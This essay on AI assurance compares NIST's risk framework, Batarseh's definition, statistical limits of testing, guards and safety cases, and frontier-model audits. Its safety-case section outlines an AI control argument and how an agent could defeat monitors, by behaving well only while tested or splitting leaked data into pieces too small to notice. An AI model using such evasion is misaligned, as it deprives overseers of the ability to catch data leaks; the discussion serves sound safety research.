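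The survey's method is harder to apply than its wording because it ranks the importance of safety by domain. Ranking energy below defence is doubtful, since a power grid failure can shut down hospitals and water pumps. A general-purpose model also has no single place in such a ranking. The same model might help a teacher write a lesson plan and an attacker write malicious code for a power station, and an assessment of its use in schools would not cover the attack.

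Developers of the largest models therefore set thresholds by capability. Google built its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels, which are thresholds for severe risks that may arise from powerful models. Its October report assesses Gemini 4 Argon in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The assessors ask what the model could do, or help someone do, regardless of which product uses it. On one question related to loss of control, they found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some parts of the work are becoming automated.

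Another reason to measure capability is statistical. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, engineers need about three million independent trials without a failure, and they cannot stage some catastrophes even once. They can instead test whether a model has a skill that such a catastrophe would require, and take precautions if it does. One weakness of this approach is that a skill is only one step towards harm, so a model might pass a test of knowledge about pathogens and still be of little help to someone in a laboratory. Another is that a model might fail the test because the testers did not draw out its full ability.

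Engineers who prefer to work domain by domain also have a serious case. Present harms are measurable, and a limited claim is easy to test. If a developer promises at most two false alarms a week, the water company can find out within months whether that is true. A conclusion about loss of control is much harder to refute. Google's assessment of that risk includes a section on its "key assumptions", and an outsider who rejects one of them may be unable to settle the matter by experiment. Skewed data and false alarms already harm people, and engineers know how to reduce both.

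Narrow systems are also easier to contain. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which experts consider infeasible for AI. The classical approach is therefore to rely on the AI as little as possible. At a water plant, a mechanical float valve can close a tank's inlet when the water gets too high, whatever the controller does. The designers can fit that valve because they know the danger is an overflow and where it would happen. The designers of a general-purpose model that writes software for thousands of companies don't know what the danger is or where it would happen, so they have to limit what the model can access and measure what it can do instead.

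## Common ground in NIST's framework and safety cases

The US government has its own list of what makes an AI system trustworthy, in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). NIST produced the framework, a voluntary guide for organisations in any sector, under a 2020 act of Congress.

NIST divides the management of AI risks into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means deciding who answers for AI risks across the organisation. At the water company, the directors would decide who may switch off the attack detector. Mapping means working out the setting and what could go wrong in it, so engineers and operators would list the people whom a missed attack or a false alarm could hurt. Measuring means assessing those risks, so the engineers would estimate the share of attacks the detector catches. Managing means acting on the risks, so the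 company would decide whether it also needed a backup valve. Most of this fits the six steps that Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh proposed in 2021, but their procedure has no separate step for governing.

NIST groups all forms of checking under "test, evaluation, verification, and validation", or TEVV, and spreads them across the lifecycle, as Batarseh and colleagues do with assurance. It takes its definition of validation from an international standard, which calls for objective evidence that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". By that definition, a detector that met its contract but led the operators to switch it off would fail validation, because its intended use is to protect a working plant.

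### Two lists of qualities

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, including control of harmful bias.

| Quality | 2021 definition | NIST's characteristics |
|---|---|---|
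| Valid | Yes | Yes, paired with "reliable" |
| Verified | Yes | No, but part of TEVV |
| Data-driven | Yes | No |
| Trustworthy | One quality among eight | The name for the whole list |
| Explainable | Yes, to a layman | Yes, to suit the person's role and skill |
| Ethical | Yes | Not as a separate characteristic |
| Fair and unbiased | Yes, with fairness to users | Yes, with fairness to wider groups |
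| Safe | No | Yes |
| Secure and resilient | No | Yes |
| Accountable and transparent | No | Yes |
| Protective of privacy | No | Yes |

Privacy and accountability are also missing from the longer definition on the Virginia Tech lab's website and from the 2022 assurance goals. Both matter at a water company. Household meter readings can show when a family is away, and if a false alarm cuts off a hospital's water, its patients will want to know who allowed the system to close valves. An assessor could raise either issue under "ethical in the context of its deployment", but only if they had already thought of it.

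NIST deals with many ethical questions under fairness, privacy and accountability, which makes them easier to check. But a use of AI can satisfy all three and still be objectionable. One example is a well-run system for cutting off service to households that fall behind on their bills.

Batarseh and colleagues require explanations that a layman can understand, a minimum that any layman can test. NIST distinguishes transparency, which covers what happened in a system, from explainability, which covers how it reached a decision, and interpretability, which covers why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. After a tank alarm, the manager may need to know only why the system raised it, while an engineer looking for a faulty sensor needs to know how the system reached that decision. NIST's account is more useful to the people who run a system, but the layman standard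 offers more to the public because a utility can't meet it with a manual that only engineers understand.

Neither list includes alignment. NIST does write that responsible practices can help "align" decisions with intended aims and values, but it means people's decisions about design and use, not the goals a model acquires in training. Other passages in NIST's chapter come closer to alignment. Its account of robustness includes limiting harm in unexpected settings, outside the operating envelope. Its advice on safety includes the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended function.

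### Balancing the qualities

Read literally, the 2021 definition requires all eight qualities at once. NIST's staff write that their seven characteristics rarely all apply in one setting, and that an analysis can reveal a trade-off without showing how to resolve it. That choice depends on the values at stake, and NIST wants organisations to make it openly and justify it. The difference is smaller in practice because Svetovidov, Rahman and Batarseh also let the order of goals depend on the setting.

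NIST's position also has a difficulty, because NIST describes trustworthiness in the same chapter as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". If that is literally true, a high score on one characteristic can never make up for a low score on another. A detector scoring 0.6 for explainability and 0.8 for security would always be more trustworthy than one scoring 0.9 for explainability and 0.5 for security, since its lowest score is higher. Yet a company might sensibly choose the less secure detector for a training simulator that no intruder can reach.

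The two ideas are compatible if an organisation sets a minimum for each characteristic that matters in its setting and makes trade-offs only above those minimums. NIST leaves the thresholds to human judgement, and Batarseh's definition doesn't specify any. NIST's *AI RMF Roadmap* (January 2023) listed guidance on trade-offs as work still to be done.

### Joint work with NIST, and the framework's revision

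Batarseh's group has worked directly with NIST scientists. *The Path to Consensus on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Freeman, Batarseh and colleagues, 2022) suggested a way to formalise assurance. Richard Kuhn, M S Raunak and Raghu Kacker of NIST co-wrote the article, which appeared in the magazine *Computer* ten months before the framework. The three also helped Chandrasekaran and colleagues present the 2022 tutorial on assurance goals.

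This collaboration does not show that Batarseh's group influenced the framework. NIST says it drew on a request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revision was still in progress in August 2026. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST also released a concept note in April 2026 for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure. Adapting general guidance to a sector is close to what Batarseh and colleagues recommend for assurance methods.

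In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness, that supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. Batarseh and his co-authors had argued on practical grounds for continued checking.

### Assurance as managing risk

MITRE cites the Batarseh survey for the general goals of assurance, but its own definition starts from risk. The wording comes from *AI Assurance*, by Robbins, Eris and colleagues, which adds that risk is managed to make a system work for the benefit of its stakeholders. The process produces a written plan for achieving and maintaining assurance.

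Stakeholders include people who never use the software, so residents of a district with too few sensors count as stakeholders from the start. A risk assessment also helps engineers decide where to spend their time. The 2021 definition gives equal weight to a confusing explanation and an invalid alarm, whereas engineers assessing risk would consider how much harm each could do and how likely it is.

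People who start from risk may overlook a hazard. A list helps prevent this because engineers who follow it have to consider fairness even if nobody has complained. MITRE uses both approaches. Its staff reviewed about 50 documents on assurance and sorted the concepts they found into 11 categories and 66 specific needs, which people can work through when looking for risks.

### Why testing is not enough

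Bloomfield and Rushby define assurance more narrowly in the June 2025 revision of their report. They call a system assured if there are good reasons to believe that it will not do certain harmful things, or will do them only very rarely. How rarely must be stated as a number, such as once in a million uses. Assurance is the process of justifying such a claim.

They argue against relying on tests alone on statistical grounds. If a system has run for *n* hours without a failure, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running another *n* hours without one. One way to derive this is to treat all failure rates as equally likely at the start. The chance of *m* more hours without a failure is then *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is 1/2 when *m* equals *n* and 1/11 when *m* is ten times *n*.

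Critical systems on airliners can't fail more than about once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, it would take more than a century.

Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by also examining how the system works. If their examination makes them 95% confident that it contains no faults, then after *n* hours without a failure, the chance of another 10*n* hours without one is at least 96%, however often a fault would cause failures. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a manufacturer can therefore test for 10,000 hours, operate its first aircraft for 100,000 hours, and use that experience to justify the next stage.

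Engineers reach that 95% by understanding the design almost completely, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI. Without that understanding, the developer of a neural network has little evidence beyond the test hours, and the odds are closer to 1/11. Even for a modest target, the tests must be a random sample of real use, and there must be a reliable way to judge each result. A simulator in which excess water vanishes when an attack ends does not meet that standard.

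Bloomfield and Rushby propose surrounding the AI with guards, which are layers of simpler systems that can overrule it. If an AI controlled the filling of a water tank, the guards could be a float valve and a short program that blocks any command that would overfill the tank. With good guards, the whole system can be dependable even if the AI is not.

Guards are harder to build when they have to recognise their surroundings. A guard for a self-driving car, for example, has to detect other vehicles and may need machine learning to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore accept that engineers also have to build confidence in the AI itself through careful training and testing, where most of Batarseh's methods belong. Guards still fit the 2021 definition because it concerns the outcomes of the whole system, and a valve that prevents a flood improves those outcomes whatever the model did.

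Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the required failure rate for existential risks might be one in a trillion. They also warn that plans for recovering from a failure do not directly address irreversible harm, though similar methods could help people notice near misses.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers can present the reasons for trusting a system in an assurance case, usually called a safety case when the claim concerns safety. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. They wrote the framework for the US Defense Department. A short case for the water tank, again with illustrative figures, might look like this:

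| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If an intruder falsifies the tank's level readings, the chance of a flood is at most 1 in 1,000 |
| Argument | A flood requires the detector to miss the attack and the float valve to fail. These failures are independent, so the chance of both is 1/10 × 1/100 |
| Evidence about the detector | It caught all of 29 staged attacks |
| Evidence about the valve | It closed in all of 299 trials |

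Each set of trials supports its own figure with 95% confidence, but the argument could still be wrong. An intruder with an accomplice at the plant could jam the valve before falsifying the readings. The two failures would then no longer be independent, and the chance of a flood could be 1 in 10. The argument also assumes that operators act on every alarm, and the case includes no evidence that they do. Two separate test reports might not have revealed either problem.

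Kapusta and colleagues describe a similar gap between specialist teams. Security testers may look for familiar software flaws without checking whether altered inputs can fool the model, while a safety board may approve a robot's machinery without knowing that such inputs could make it move dangerously. A shared claim gives both teams a reason to examine how altered inputs could affect the robot's movement. They can use Batarseh's list to decide what to gather evidence about, but they still have to explain why the evidence is sufficient.

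### A safety case for a frontier model

Researchers have started to apply this method to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI agent working inside an AI company will not leak sensitive data. The argument relies on tests of the company's safeguards, not on the agent being aligned. In these tests, a red team playing the attacker builds models that try to leak data in an imitation of the agent's working environment.

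The argument depends on three further claims: that the red team has brought out the model's full ability to leak data, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use, and that the developer estimates the real risk cautiously from the test results. The claim about the red team is probably the weakest. If its models leak nothing, the cause could be good safeguards or a poor red team, and the results would look the same. A more capable model may also find methods that nobody on the red team considered.

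Assurance engineers and alignment researchers can work together on a safety case. Suppose a developer has two monitors that each miss 1% of attempted leaks, and claims that only one attempt in 10,000 will get past both. An assurance engineer would ask whether the tests resemble real tasks, whether there were enough tests to support the 1% figures, and whether the monitors fail independently.

An alignment researcher can suggest how the agent might defeat this evidence. If the monitors are copies of the same model, they may share a blind spot, and as many as one attempt in 100 could succeed. The agent might recognise the test and behave well until it ends, or split the data into pieces too small for either monitor to notice. Each objection applies to a particular step, so the developer can test it with an experiment or make a weaker claim. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise want people to challenge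 a case's arguments systematically. But no one can list everything a more capable model might try, so answering the known objections does not prove the claim.

### Independent audits

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

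Auditors do not yet have settled standards. *Mind the Gap*, an article on the website of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, says that audit frameworks and the criteria for accrediting auditors are still evolving, and that assurance for systems based on large language models is in its infancy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that in August the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models without publishing it. Auditors can't apply that framework while it is unpublished.

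NIST has a centre that tests frontier models, but the centre's independence is in question. It began as the AI Safety Institute, was later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research. However, later that month NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the centre was asking for public comments on a draft. "Uplift" is the help a model gives people beyond what they already know.

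The centre's work with the company Scale AI is a useful example for auditors. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale did not circulate widely, so that models could not learn the test. Scale evaluated about 30 models and found that they usually answered a question even when they identified possible harmful uses for it.

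Because assurance in Batarseh's definition applies at every stage, an auditor could ask for records from before training, including how the developer selected its data and whether it removed test questions. To apply the term "verified", the auditor could check whether the work at each stage met the conditions the developer had set at the start. Because Batarseh and colleagues judge outcomes where a decision takes effect, the auditor could examine what an agent did to customers' files as well as its test scores. A summary that a layman can understand would also help legislators and the public judge the audit.

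Other parts of the list would be difficult to audit. Two auditors could disagree about whether a model is "ethical" or "fair to its users", so it might be more useful to check who made those decisions and whether they recorded their reasons. NIST's list is a better guide to security, including whether someone could steal the model. On catastrophic risk, the developer would need to state a claim precise enough to test, such as that a model falls below a given capability threshold, and the auditor would then have to try to disprove it.
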